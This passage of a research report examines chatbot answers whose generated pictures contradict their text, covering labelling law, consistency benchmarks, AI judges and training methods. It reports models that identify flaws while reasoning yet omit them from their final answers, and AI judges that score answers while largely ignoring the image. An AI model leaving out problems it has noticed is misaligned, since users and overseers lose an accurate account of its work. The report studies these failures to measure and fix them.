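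The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers content that resembles existing people, objects or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In its full guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and says that content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. One of its examples is a generated product image that misleads people about what the product is like or how it is used. A company that put the realistic hair picture in an advertisement would therefore probably have to label it. A cartoon of the same two heads might not need a label, although it could suggest the same claim about the supplement.

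It is less clear that anyone has to put a visible label on a picture that a chatbot draws for one private user. The user isn't acting professionally, and the machine-readable mark is invisible. The Commission says such marks can't replace a visible label where the Act requires one.

A visible label needs to say only that AI generated or altered the content. A voluntary code of practice offers three icons, which Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice* describes as marking deepfakes, fully generated content and partly altered content. None of the icons indicates that content is untrue. The Commission's guidelines distinguish authenticity (where content came from) from truthfulness (whether it is factually correct). A generated diagram of a hair follicle can be accurate, while a genuine photograph of a man after a hair transplant needs no label even if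 its caption misleads viewers by crediting a supplement.

The label "AI-generated" is therefore weaker than the warnings in the experiments, which told viewers that a video was fake or that its content was probably false. Even so, in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), which Clark and Lewandowsky cite, Wittenberg, Epstein and others found that such labels reduced belief in online content but hardly changed people's stated willingness to engage with it. If labels reduce belief in every picture equally, people will also trust the accurate follicle diagram less. US advertising regulators already consider a disclosure inadequate if the ad's overall impression still misleads, and "AI-generated" doesn't mention the supplement.

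The person who asked about baldness may learn nothing from the label, because they probably know that the chatbot made the picture. The label is more useful when somebody copies the picture into a social media post. The platform's software may detect the machine-readable mark and label the picture as AI-generated, but the sentence about missing studies will remain in the original chat.

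## Testing whether generated text and images agree

A company would have less need for labels and warnings if it caught answers whose text and images disagree before users saw them. People can check a few hundred answers by hand, but OpenAI's systems alone generate billions of images a week, so most of the checking has to be automatic. The automatic methods began mainly as tests of whether an image matched its prompt. They are better at detecting visible contradictions, such as walnuts on a cake described as nut-free, than at working out what a before-and-after picture implies.

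### From similarity scores to AI judges

Jack Hessel and colleagues published an early method, CLIPScore, in 2021. It relies on CLIP, the encoder that learned to match captions with images. CLIP converts a text and an image into two embeddings, and the score depends on the angle between them:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text, image), 0)

The cosine is higher when the two embeddings point in more similar directions. The factor of 2.5 is there only to spread the scores out, since the cosine rarely exceeds about 0.4 in practice.

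Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the score. Suppose a picture of regrown hair has a cosine of 0.30 with "the supplement regrows hair" and 0.29 with "the supplement does not regrow hair". The scores are 0.75 and 0.725, although the picture supports the first sentence and conflicts with the second. CLIP learned by picking the right caption for each image from a large batch. The wrong captions were usually about something else, so CLIP could do well while mostly ignoring the word "not".

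A low score doesn't indicate a contradiction either. A photograph of a comb doesn't contradict the sentence about missing studies, but it would probably score lower than the before-and-after picture, which is closer to the subject.

In 2023, Yushi Hu and colleagues introduced TIFA, which replaces the similarity score with questions. A language model turns the text into questions with expected answers, and another model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match. For "a cake with white icing and no walnuts", the questions might be "Is there a cake?", "What colour is the icing?" and "Are there walnuts?" A picture of a cake with white icing and walnuts would score two out of three, and the developer could see which question it failed.

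Later methods refined this idea. The Davidsonian Scene Graph arranges the questions so that some depend on others. For example, if the cake has no icing, the question about the icing's colour is skipped. VQAScore, from 2024, uses a single question, roughly "Does this figure show [the text]?", and takes the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its score.

All of these methods rely on the text describing something visible. The sentence "No study has shown that the supplement regrows hair" describes almost nothing that a language model could turn into a question about the picture. Taking the questions from the image prompt wouldn't help, because the picture would match its prompt even if it contradicted the text.

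*Bringing The Consistency Gap* (2025) adapts question-based checking to interleaved output. A language model judges pairs of questions and answers about the text and images, and its answer probabilities become a score between zero and one. The criteria include whether the output depicts cause and effect accurately, which is closer to the error in the hair answer. The researchers added this test after their method had improved scores only marginally on a broader six-metric test. They suspected that the benefit was specific to coherence between text and images. That is plausible because a broad score dilutes any single improvement, but a measure chosen after a disappointing result needs independent confirmation.

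Most newer benchmarks use an AI judge with a rubric, which is either a list of criteria or a description of what each score means. For UEval, Li and colleagues had an AI model draft separate criteria for each question from a reference answer, and people then corrected the criteria. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share it meets. Other benchmarks give the judge the same general instructions for every answer. Embeddings are still used mainly to compare images with each other, for example to detect when a model draws nearly the same picture twice.

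UEval's criteria for factual questions mainly check whether an answer contains the important information from the reference, so a picture is more likely to lose points for omitting information than for adding a false claim. A rubric could catch the hair picture if it included the criterion "the picture must not suggest that the supplement works".

### Comparing claims in pairs

A test for contradictions could follow the definition at the start of this report quite directly.

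1. List the claims in the text, keeping every "not" and "might".
2. List the claims in the picture without looking at the answer's text.
3. Compare each claim from the text with each claim from the picture. Either one entails the other (it can't be true unless the other is), or they contradict each other, or neither.
4. Report the share of answers with at least one contradiction.

The text stays hidden in step 2 because someone who has just read that no study exists may interpret the picture to match. Whoever lists the claims should still see the user's question. With only the picture, they can report a bald head and a head with hair, but can't know that a supplement is involved.

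The hair picture shows the first two claims in the table and implies the last two. The columns compare each claim with the chatbot's cautious sentence and with a blunter one.

| Claim from the picture | "No study has shown that the supplement regrows hair" | "The supplement does not regrow hair" |
|---|---|---|
| A man is bald on the left | Neither | Neither |
| The same man has thick hair on the right | Neither | Neither |
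| The supplement regrows hair | Neither | Contradiction |
| A study showed that the supplement regrows hair | Contradiction | Contradiction |

A check limited to visible objects finds no contradiction in either column. If the check also covers implied claims, both versions of the answer fail, but the cautious one fails only because of the last claim. Small changes in wording can change the result. If the last claim were "somebody tried the supplement and it worked", it would no longer contradict the cautious sentence, since one man's experience isn't a study.

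The result also depends on how many viewers must draw a conclusion from the picture for it to count as a claim. In the invented survey described earlier, the before-and-after picture increased by 30 percentage points the share of people who thought that someone had tested the supplement successfully. The answer would pass if the threshold were half of viewers, but fail if it were 20%. US advertising regulators object when a disclosure leaves even "a significant minority" misled, so they would presumably prefer the lower threshold. Any published contradiction rate should state the threshold used.

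Step 4 counts answers because a rate per pair would make long answers look harmless. An answer with ten claims in the text and eight in the picture has 80 pairs, so a single serious contradiction would make up only 1.25% of them. But the number of pairs also causes false alarms. Suppose that software wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of harmless pairs, independently of one another. The chance that it flags a perfectly faithful answer is then

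1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%. People would therefore have to confirm the contradictions it reports, which is still much less work than reading every pair.

A developer might also want to know how severe each contradiction is. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) has a five-point scale for text overlaid on an image to mislead a model. Peripheral details that don't negate the right answer get 1, a wrong colour or material gets 3, and a reversal such as "increase" for "decrease" gets 5. The scale measures how directly two descriptions clash, not how much harm the clash could do. A drawing with the red cable plugged in where the text says blue would get only a 3, even if following the drawing could destroy the appliance.

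### Tests that compare facts across tasks

The published method closest to this procedure is in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). It starts with a real image and a list of facts about the objects in it, their properties and how they relate to one another. A model draws a new image from a description of everything on the list, and separately answers one question about the original image for each fact. The test measures how often the new image and the answers agree on a fact. *Unison* (2026) similarly asks a model a question about a given image, and asks a separate judge the same question about the picture the model drew from the caption.

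*Unison* warns of "spurious consistency", where a model's text and image agree but are both wrong. For example, a model might look at a picture of five people, count six, and then draw six. This is a flaw for a test of understanding, but the answer "six" would still be faithful to the drawing, so a benchmark would have to measure accuracy separately.

Both tests compare what a model does in different tasks, as Jiang and colleagues did when they requested the same answer in text and in an image. Users never see the two results together as one answer. A developer could check the comparison step itself with the captions that Popordanoska and colleagues altered, because the right result is known in advance. But each caption changes only one object or visible property, so software could pass this test and still miss everything that a picture implies.

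### What the benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks score complete answers that contain both text and images. *Wan-Weaver* (Xing, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents WeaverBench, whose requests range from recipes to news reports. In October, *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from real travel guides, encyclopedia articles, recipes and cartoon stories. UniWeaver-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, followed in November. Wang and colleagues developed the scoring method ILScore for their model ILLUME-X.

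The table also includes two older benchmarks, OpenING and ISG-Bench, with results from these newer papers. The last column gives the highest score on the part of each benchmark that comes closest to measuring agreement between text and images. The model with that score is often not the one with the best overall score.

| Benchmark | Results from | Size | Best overall | Best for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
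| UEval | Li and colleagues | 1,000 questions | 66.4 of 100 | Not separate |
| WeaverBench | Xing and colleagues | 512 requests | 8.43 of 10 | 8.31 |
| ILScore | Wang and colleagues | 8 kinds of task | 5.34 of 10 | 4.09 |
| IntReal | Yu and colleagues | 600 samples | 84.8 of 100 | 87.3 |
| UniWeaver-Bench | Chen and colleagues | 120 tasks | 87.1 of 100 | 83.7 |
| OpenING | Xing and colleagues | Over 2,000 samples | 8.85 of 10 | 9.27 |
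| ISG-Bench | Wang and colleagues | 8 kinds of task | 6.26 of 10 | Not separate |

None of these numbers measures how often generated text and images contradict each other. They also can't be compared with one another, because the tests used different tasks, judges and models. None of the tests included GPT-6 or ChatGPT Images 2.0, so the results are weak evidence about the products most people use now.

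WeaverBench comes closest to naming the problem. Its judge rates how well each image matches the text next to it, with a written description for every score from 0 to 10. An answer gets 0 if an image "directly contradicts its adjacent text" and 1 if the pairing seems random. Xing and colleagues report this rating separately in their appendix, but only as an average. The highest is 8.31, for Google's Nano Banana. If a share z of its answers got 0, then even perfect scores for all the others would give an average of only 10 × (1 − z). Therefore

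10 × (1 − z) ≥ 8.31

and z can be at most 0.169. The share of answers that the judge considered directly contradictory could be anything from zero to 17%.

Even an exact count of zeros might be misleading. A repair manual with one wrong drawing out of six would probably get a middling score, since the description for 5 is "moderate alignment in some image-text pairs". The rating also covers mood and style, and the hair picture might score well on both.

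UniWeaver-Bench has a separate criterion for each passage and its image, so a wrong drawing gets its own rating even when the other images are good. Chen and colleagues also report agreement as a separate score, which rises from 14.0 for the open model BAGEL with a minimal setup to 83.7 for BAGEL with their planning system and extra training. Three AI judges rate each criterion as met, partly met or not met. If their ratings differ by more than one level, the criterion scores zero. A zero may therefore mean that the image contradicts the text, that it is irrelevant, or that one judge rated the criterion as met and another as not met.

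ILScore's "image-text accuracy" rating combines agreement with other qualities. The judge considers coherence, factual accuracy, relevance, logical order, and creativity and originality, so an answer's creativity could offset a contradiction between its text and images. Wang and colleagues devised ILScore partly because several of ISG-Bench's metrics depend on the structure of the output and tend to fail when a model doesn't follow the expected template. InterleavedBench, another older benchmark, rates coherence between text and images as one of five qualities, which also include helpfulness and image quality.

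A model can also score high on coherence by repeating nearly the same image. Xing and colleagues point out that this may be why Nano Banana had the best score for coherence between text and images on OpenING. A model that draws the same plain cake for every step of a recipe has few opportunities to contradict the text, but its images don't help the cook much.

### Partial credit and borrowed text

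IntReal's measure of agreement, called Context Fidelity, works like TIFA with a longer text. An AI model reads the beginning of a real article, including its pictures, and lists what the next image should show. The model under test then draws that image, and a judge checks it against the list. If the list has R requirements and the image meets K of them, the score is 0 when K = 0, and otherwise

0.5 + 0.5 × (K − 1) / (R − 1).

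Suppose that a recipe calls for a cake on a plate, white icing and no nuts. A picture that gets the plate and the icing right but adds walnuts meets two of the three requirements, so it scores

0.5 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

A score of three quarters is generous for a picture that could send someone with a nut allergy to hospital. Yu and colleagues wanted to distinguish partial success from complete failure, which is reasonable for a test of drawing ability, but readers can learn little from the average score about how often a picture contradicts the text.

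The text in this test also comes from the real article, not from the model that generates the picture, so the Context Fidelity scores don't show how well a model's pictures fit its own sentences. The open model SenseNova-U1 has the best Context Fidelity score, 87.3, while Google's Nano Banana 2, which has the best overall score, gets 76.7.

UEval has a related limitation because it scores text and images separately, with about half of its criteria for each. GPT-5-Thinking averaged 83.8 on text and 49.1 on images, but the images may have lost some points for omissions rather than contradictions. Four of the nine models can't produce text and images together, so Li and colleagues gave each of them the same question twice, once for the text and once for the images. Any contradictions in those answers come partly from combining separate outputs.

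Some of UEval's 10,417 criteria concern agreement between text and images. One, for a guide to drawing an emoji, requires each image to show the action in the step with the same number. If somebody labelled all such criteria, they could report how often models fail them, though that figure would include omissions as well as contradictions.

### Requests that call for invented evidence

One WeaverBench request is for a news article about a "river cleanup day", with before-and-after pictures of the shoreline and a bar chart of the total weight of waste collected. The benchmark gives a model a higher score when its pictures and text fit together, so a convincing pair of shoreline pictures would score well even though neither is a real photograph. The text and images in an answer can agree perfectly while both present invented evidence.

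A benchmark's requests also affect how often text and images can contradict each other. UniWeaver-Bench has a family of before-and-after tasks, but it groups them with recipes, repairs and assembly, where the pictured change is presumably supposed to happen. An accurate answer to the hair question, by contrast, would say that nobody has shown the change to occur. Stories and travel guides seldom deny anything, so a model that always draws the claim under discussion could do well on them.

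Researchers could estimate a contradiction rate using IntReal, which already requires models to write and illustrate complete answers to 600 prompts. If people confirmed contradictions in 30 of the 600 answers, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. That estimate would apply only to requests like IntReal's. A set of questions whose correct answer is "no" or "nobody knows" would probably produce a higher rate, and would be more relevant to people who ask chatbots whether a supplement works.

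## Whether AI judges and human testers notice the conflict

A judge must take in both the text and the picture to compare their claims, and AI judges often don't. When researchers give models a text and a picture that conflict, some models nearly always answer from the text and others usually answer from the picture. Most models' answers don't mention the conflict unless someone asks about it.

### Which channel models follow

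Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on questions about photographs, documents, mathematics problems and web pages. They paired each image with a short text that pointed to a wrong answer, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. The table covers questions that a model answered differently from the image alone than from the text alone. It shows how often the model repeated the text's answer when it had both, excluding replies that matched neither answer.

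| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79% of the questions about photographs correctly without text, but only 29% when the photographs came with the wrong text. Telling a model whether to focus on the text or the image made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 16.8% of cases when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

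Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) found in *Mixed Signals* that a model's preference also depends on how hard the image and the text are to use. They paired images with altered text in five sets of problems from mathematics, science and spatial description, and counted only problems that a model solved when text and image agreed. Their employer, Megagon Labs, covers six models in its summary, *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* The share of answers that followed the image minus the share that followed the text ranged from −74.4 to +56.8 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

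In one task, models had to decide whether two points in a network were connected. They tended to follow the written list of connections when there were fewer than 10, and almost always followed the drawing when there were 32 or more. Similarly, they solved a simple linear equation from its text but often read the solutions of a more complicated one off its graph. On spatial descriptions, such as whether one object was above another, GPT-4o favoured the image overall, while the other models in the original paper favoured the text.

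Some models favour the picture even on simple material. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) asked four small models to report either what an image showed or what its caption described. Two of them, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption.

A model might follow the text because the text is clearer, or because the model gives text more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these explanations by testing four open models with the question alone, with the text, with the image, and with both. Their formula is

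s = π + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V

Here s is the model's preference, in log-odds, for the text's answer over the image's answer, and π is the same preference when the model has only the question. The terms e_T and e_V are the changes in that preference that the text and the image each cause on their own, and β_T and β_V are the weights on those changes when the model has both. The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences on new examples.

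Qwen3.5, for instance, gave text about two thirds as much weight as images. On documents, the text's evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the image's, so the text's influence relative to the image's was 0.66 × 1.44 ≈ 0.95, and the model leaned slightly towards the image. On real-world scenes, the text's evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so its relative influence was 0.675 × 2.88 ≈ 1.94, and the model leaned towards the text. The texts had an advantage throughout because they stated the answer, while the models had to work it out from the image.

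*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested the most recent models in this research, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on 229 charts, each paired with a written report that supported a different answer. Among replies that matched one of the two sources, GPT-5.6-Luna gave the chart's answer 96.5% of the time and Gemini 85.6%, even with the chart slightly blurred. With heavier blurring, both models chose the report's answer more often. When the image was just a picture of a written arithmetic problem and the text was a different problem, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the text's answer in 66% of replies that matched either source in one run and 60% in another. Both models predate GPT-6, which none of these studies tested.

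The researchers mostly made the text wrong and left the image accurate, whereas in the hair answer the image is wrong. A model that follows the text would correctly conclude that no study supports the supplement, but it might therefore be a poor judge of whether the picture misleads anyone.

### Whether models mention the disagreement

*MMPCBench* gave 14 models questions with planted flaws and no hint that anything was wrong. In 284 of the questions, the text contradicted the image. On average, the models pointed out 30.7% of these contradictions. Gemini-3-Pro pointed out 70.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.8% and GPT-5.2 16.2%. Models got no credit for silently correcting a mistake, so they may have noticed more conflicts than their scores show.

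Some models identified a flaw while reasoning but left it out of their answer. The researchers could compare the reasoning of five models with their final responses. On average, 46% of the flaws of all kinds that a model identified while reasoning were missing from its response.

False alarms also matter if a developer wants to use such a model as a filter. Gemini-3-Pro wrongly flagged 1.25% of questions that had no flaw, while Qwen3-VL-235B, which pointed out 66.9% of the contradictions, wrongly flagged 18.8%. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 illustrated answers contain a contradiction and that these rates carry over. Gemini would correctly flag about 35 answers and wrongly flag 12. Qwen would correctly flag about 33 and wrongly flag 179, so people would read roughly five false alarms for every real contradiction.

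A developer can tell an AI judge to look for contradictions. According to Megagon Labs, GPT-4o detected conflicts about the shape of a mathematical function with 87.3% accuracy when asked directly, and the smaller models did worse. Users rarely ask a chatbot whether its picture matches its text, so a model's failure to mention conflicts unprompted is a more serious problem for them than for developers.

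### Judges that barely use the picture

AI judges often compare two written answers to a question about an image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested six judges without the image and found that their agreement with people's choices fell by less than five percentage points. On one of two benchmarks, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

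The AI judges relied on how informative an answer seemed. When people preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 85% of the time. When people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other contained a mistake, GPT-4o agreed only 26% of the time.

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 judges. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers replaced the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture. The table gives the average drop in score as a percentage of the largest possible drop. For example, a drop from 9 to 5 is 4 of a possible 8 points, or 50%.

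| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 96% |
| o3 | 28% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8% | 21% |

If its score fell by 30%, an answer that had scored 9 would still get 6.6 beside a picture of something else. Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged VGUBench, the test that asked models to write their answers inside images. It gave those images very low scores, so excessive leniency can't explain that result, but the model would be a risky choice for checking illustrated answers.

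Misreading the image explains only part of the problem. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a number of objects, while keeping the reasoning plausible. A judge called Flex-Judge failed to prefer the correct version in 23.5% of comparisons. This total comprises 9.4% of comparisons in which it also answered a direct question about the image wrongly, and 14.1% in which it answered that question correctly.

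These judges all scored text about a given image. If they behave similarly with illustrated answers, a judge could read the accurate sentence about missing studies, mostly ignore the before-and-after picture, and give the answer full marks. A benchmark using this judge would report few contradictions, and a developer who relied on it might release a chatbot that misleads people who look mainly at the pictures.

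### Making judges look

A developer could have the judge describe the picture before it sees the text. Zou and colleagues tried something similar by having the judge write a caption and then compare the two answers. This didn't help GPT-4o, whose agreement with people was 65.8%. The captions often left out the details on which the answers differed.

The judge did better when it corrected both answers against the image, merged them, and compared the originals with the corrected version. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 75.8%, although judging took about twice as long. However, the judge could still see the text while it examined the image. Running the model separately on the image and the text, then comparing the results, avoids this. With this method, GPT-4o detected conflicts with 81.3% accuracy on the task about connected points.

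Even an accurate description can miss an implied claim, so the judge would also need to answer a question such as "What would someone who had asked about this supplement conclude from the picture?" None of these experiments tested how well judges predict viewers' conclusions.

Developers can check any judge with contradictions they plant themselves. They could start with faithful illustrated answers and edit the pictures, for example by adding walnuts to a nut-free cake or making one bar of a chart too tall. The test set should also include unedited answers, to count false alarms, and implied contradictions that people have confirmed. Developers should score each type of contradiction separately.

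Planted errors can also be used for training. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge to rank a correct answer first, an answer with a visual mistake second, and an answer with both a visual mistake and faulty reasoning last. Its error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%.

### An experiment with viewers

Even a better AI judge wouldn't show what people believe. In earlier experiments, Polish students went with a narrator's account when photographs contradicted it, while cheerful beach pictures kept a clear warning about heat from having its usual effect. A model's preference for words or images can't be used to predict whether a chatbot's users would respond like the students or like the people who saw the beach pictures.

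To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see one of four versions of the same answer: only the text, only the image, both, or neither. Everyone would see the user's question. They would then say whether they believe the disputed claim, here that the supplement regrows hair. The text should deny that claim outright, because "no study has shown it" leaves room for belief. (Surveys used in advertising law compare groups in much the same way, but they usually ask what an advertisement suggests, which people can report without believing it.)

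The image's weight is

w = (both − text only) / (image only − text only)

where each term is the share of that group who believe the claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% believe it after the text, 80% after the image and 50% after both. Then

w = (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5

so the combined answer leaves belief halfway between the two. A weight of 0 would mean that adding the image changed nothing, and a weight of 1 that people believed the claim as often as if they had never seen the text.

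The formula doesn't use the group that saw neither the image nor the text, but that group's level of belief affects how to interpret the weight. If 40% of the group believe the claim, the text alone lowered belief by 20 points and the image alone raised it by 40. If 80% believe it, the image alone didn't raise belief, and the weight of 0.5 means only that the image cancelled half of the text's effect, perhaps by distracting people.

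This group also allows a comparison with the formula that Barua and colleagues used. If people gave the text and the image their full separate effects, the odds of belief after both would be the odds after each one multiplied together and divided by the odds with neither. With 40% believing at the start, that gives

(20/80) × (80/20) / (40/60) = 1.5

or 60% belief. The invented result of 50% is lower, so these viewers would have given the image somewhat less weight, or the text somewhat more, than each had alone. This treats the group as if it were one person, which is a rough approximation.

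Researchers could test an AI judge on the same four versions. If its weight for the image were 0.1 and people's were 0.5, the judge would probably underestimate how often the picture misleads people. The comparison would need dozens of different answers, since the weight for one hair picture is weak evidence of the weight for charts or repair manuals.

### When the weight is unstable

The weight becomes unreliable when the text and the image lead to similar levels of belief, because the formula then divides by a small number. If SE is the standard error of a group's result, the standard error of the weight is approximately

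√[SE(both)² + (1 − w)² × SE(text)² + w² × SE(image)²] / |image only − text only|

With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the example above runs from about 0.37 to 0.63. If the text and image groups were instead at 48% and 52%, and the group that saw both were at 50%, the weight would again be 0.5, but the interval would run from roughly −1.6 to 2.6. If the text and image groups were equal, the weight would be undefined. Researchers should therefore publish the four percentages along with the weight, and pretest their material to check that the text and the image lead people to different conclusions.

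A weight outside 0 to 1 isn't necessarily an error. Belief after seeing both the image and the text could exceed belief after seeing the image alone if careful-sounding text made the whole answer seem trustworthy. It could also fall below belief after seeing the text alone if the mismatch made people suspicious of the picture.

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that half the viewers trusted the picture and half trusted the text, or that everyone was unsure. Asking viewers to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 would help to tell these apart. Researchers could ask at the very end whether the text and the picture disagreed, because asking earlier would prompt people to look for a conflict they might otherwise have missed.

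### Memory and action

The image may influence people more as they forget the text, so an immediate test can't show what they will believe later. Some participants should answer for the first time after a month, because answering immediately would give them practice in recalling the answer. They should report what they remember of the text and the picture separately from what they believe.

Buying the supplement needs a separate measure because beliefs alone don't determine what people buy. Someone who thinks the supplement has a 20% chance of working may still buy it for $10, while someone convinced that it works may not buy it because they don't mind being bald. Researchers could give participants a small bonus to keep or spend on the supplement, which is more informative than asking whether they intend to buy it.

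## Training models to keep text and pictures consistent

Before training a model not to mislead people with pictures, a developer has to decide what counts as misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish documents on how their models should behave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the assistant must not silently apply a developer's instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless the instructions are confidential. In one example, a developer has told the chatbot to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the Sun is in miles. The document counts answering only "about 150 million kilometers" as misleading, although the figure is right, because it hides the conflict between the instruction and the question. The hair picture also misleads without a false sentence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the company wants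 Claude to avoid "deceptive" actions. That word is harder to apply to pictures, since deception usually implies intent. Both passages cover more than sentences, though neither mentions generated images.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Someone who asks how soon a hair supplement will start working assumes that it works, and a before-and-after picture would support that assumption even if the text questioned it.

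Any such rule needs an exception for fiction. As thezvi mentions in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for cases such as playing devil's advocate. A poster for an invented hair tonic, made at a user's request, seems similar because nobody takes it as the chatbot's own view.

These documents describe goals. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its Model Spec is partly a target and that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. The methods below train models towards a target, though most aim to match a picture to its prompt.

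### UniCorn: proposing, drawing and judging

Unified models can often recognise a bad picture more reliably than they can draw a good one. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *UniCorn*, used this difference to train BAGEL without human labels or a stronger model. The method has four steps:

1. BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts in ten categories, such as counting, spatial layout and lettering.
2. It draws eight pictures for each prompt, with different random seeds and settings.
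3. It explains what is right and wrong with each picture and scores it from 0 to 10. If none of the eight scores at least 7, the prompt drops out.
4. It trains on the results. About 5,000 examples teach it to draw the best picture from the prompt, 5,000 to write the prompt from the picture, 3,000 to predict the score and its explanation, and 1,000 to turn a worse picture into a better one.

The table gives scores out of 100 before and after this training.

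| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following short prompts (TIIF) | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Drawing the right number of objects (CompBench) | 70.4 | 83.5 |
| Lettering in pictures (OneIG) | 24.4 | 46.8 |
| Recovering the prompt from its own picture (UniCycle) | 36.6 | 46.5 |

Training took about seven hours on eight Nvidia H800 chips, presumably not counting the time needed to generate and judge 40,000 pictures. The examples that involve writing were essential. When Han and colleagues trained BAGEL only to generate pictures, its score on one test of image understanding fell from 1,685 to 311.

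UniCorn did not significantly improve results on negation, as in "a bed without a cat", an example from The Decoder's *Chinese researchers diagnose AI image models with aphasia-like disorder, develop self-healing framework*. Han and colleagues also list counting as a weakness, despite the higher score in the table. They think a model trained on its own judgments can't supervise such tasks well. If it misses the word "without" when scoring images, it will give high scores to beds with cats and learn to draw more of them.

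Choosing the best of eight pictures can also magnify a judge's occasional mistakes. Suppose that all eight pictures for a prompt are wrong and that the judge independently overlooks the error in 10% of wrong pictures. The chance that at least one gets a high score is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

and that picture then becomes a training example. If the judge has a consistent blind spot, all eight may pass.

### Recovering the text from the picture

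The last row of the table comes from a test that Han and colleagues built on a loop from text to picture and back. A model draws a picture from a prompt, then answers questions about the picture. It passes only if every answer matches the prompt. The same loop can provide a reward for training:

reward = similarity(T, T′)

where T is the original text and T′ is the text that a model writes after seeing only the picture. CycleReward, a method from 2025, uses loops like this one to rank alternative pictures for a text, and alternative captions for a picture, so that a reward model can learn from the rankings without human ratings. Reconstruction alignment, also from 2025, starts with a picture. The understanding half of a unified model converts it into embeddings, and the model learns to redraw the original from them. Han and colleagues report that UniCorn scored higher than reconstruction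 alignment on TIIF with only 1,000 training samples.

A loop rewards pictures whose content a model can put back into words, so it works better for descriptions of objects, such as a cake with white icing, than for sentences about evidence. If T is "no study has shown that the supplement regrows hair", the before-and-after picture should get a low reward, because a model would probably describe it as hair growing back. But an accurate diagram of a hair follicle would also get a low reward. Printing the sentence across the picture would most surely earn a high one. If T is instead the prompt for the image generator, the before-and-after picture could get the maximum reward.

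The loop can also hide an error when the same model draws the picture and checks it. A model asked for five ducks might draw six, count five and pass the check. Han and colleagues replaced BAGEL's prompts and judgments with those of a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. BAGEL then scored slightly higher on TIIF (74.4 against 73.8) but lower on the loop test (40.0 against 46.5). They take this as evidence that training on a model's own judgments coordinates its abilities better. But training on its own judgments may also have partly taught BAGEL to draw pictures that BAGEL itself reads correctly, which would help less when a person looks at them.

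### Rewarding the text and the image together

Another approach applies one reward to both a model's words and its picture. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta, again on BAGEL, in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. With another model's help, they wrote about 3,500 prompts on things BAGEL often gets wrong, such as positions, numbers and lettering. BAGEL responded to each prompt 100 times, first writing its reasoning and then drawing a picture. A smaller model used a single yes-or-no question to score how well each picture matched its prompt, as VQAScore does, and that score became the reward.

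The training then gave each sample a weight,

w = exp(5z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the reward exceeds the average. An average sample has a weight of 1. One standard deviation above the average, the weight is about 148, and one below it, about 0.007. BAGEL therefore learned almost entirely from its successes. The researchers applied the weights to the training loss for the text, the loss for the image, or both, and compared the results on two tests scored from 0 to 1.

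| Weighted loss | Objects and their properties (GenEval) | Lettering (OneIG) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| Neither | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| Text | 0.79 | 0.057 |
| Image | 0.80 | 0.077 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.189 |

Weighting both losses worked best. On GenEval, changing only the random seed moved BAGEL's score between 0.769 and 0.790 when it drew without reasoning, so this was the only version that clearly improved on the original. Scores hardly changed for long, detailed prompts or for prompts that need world knowledge. The pictures for a given prompt became more alike, with diversity falling from 0.209 to 0.141.

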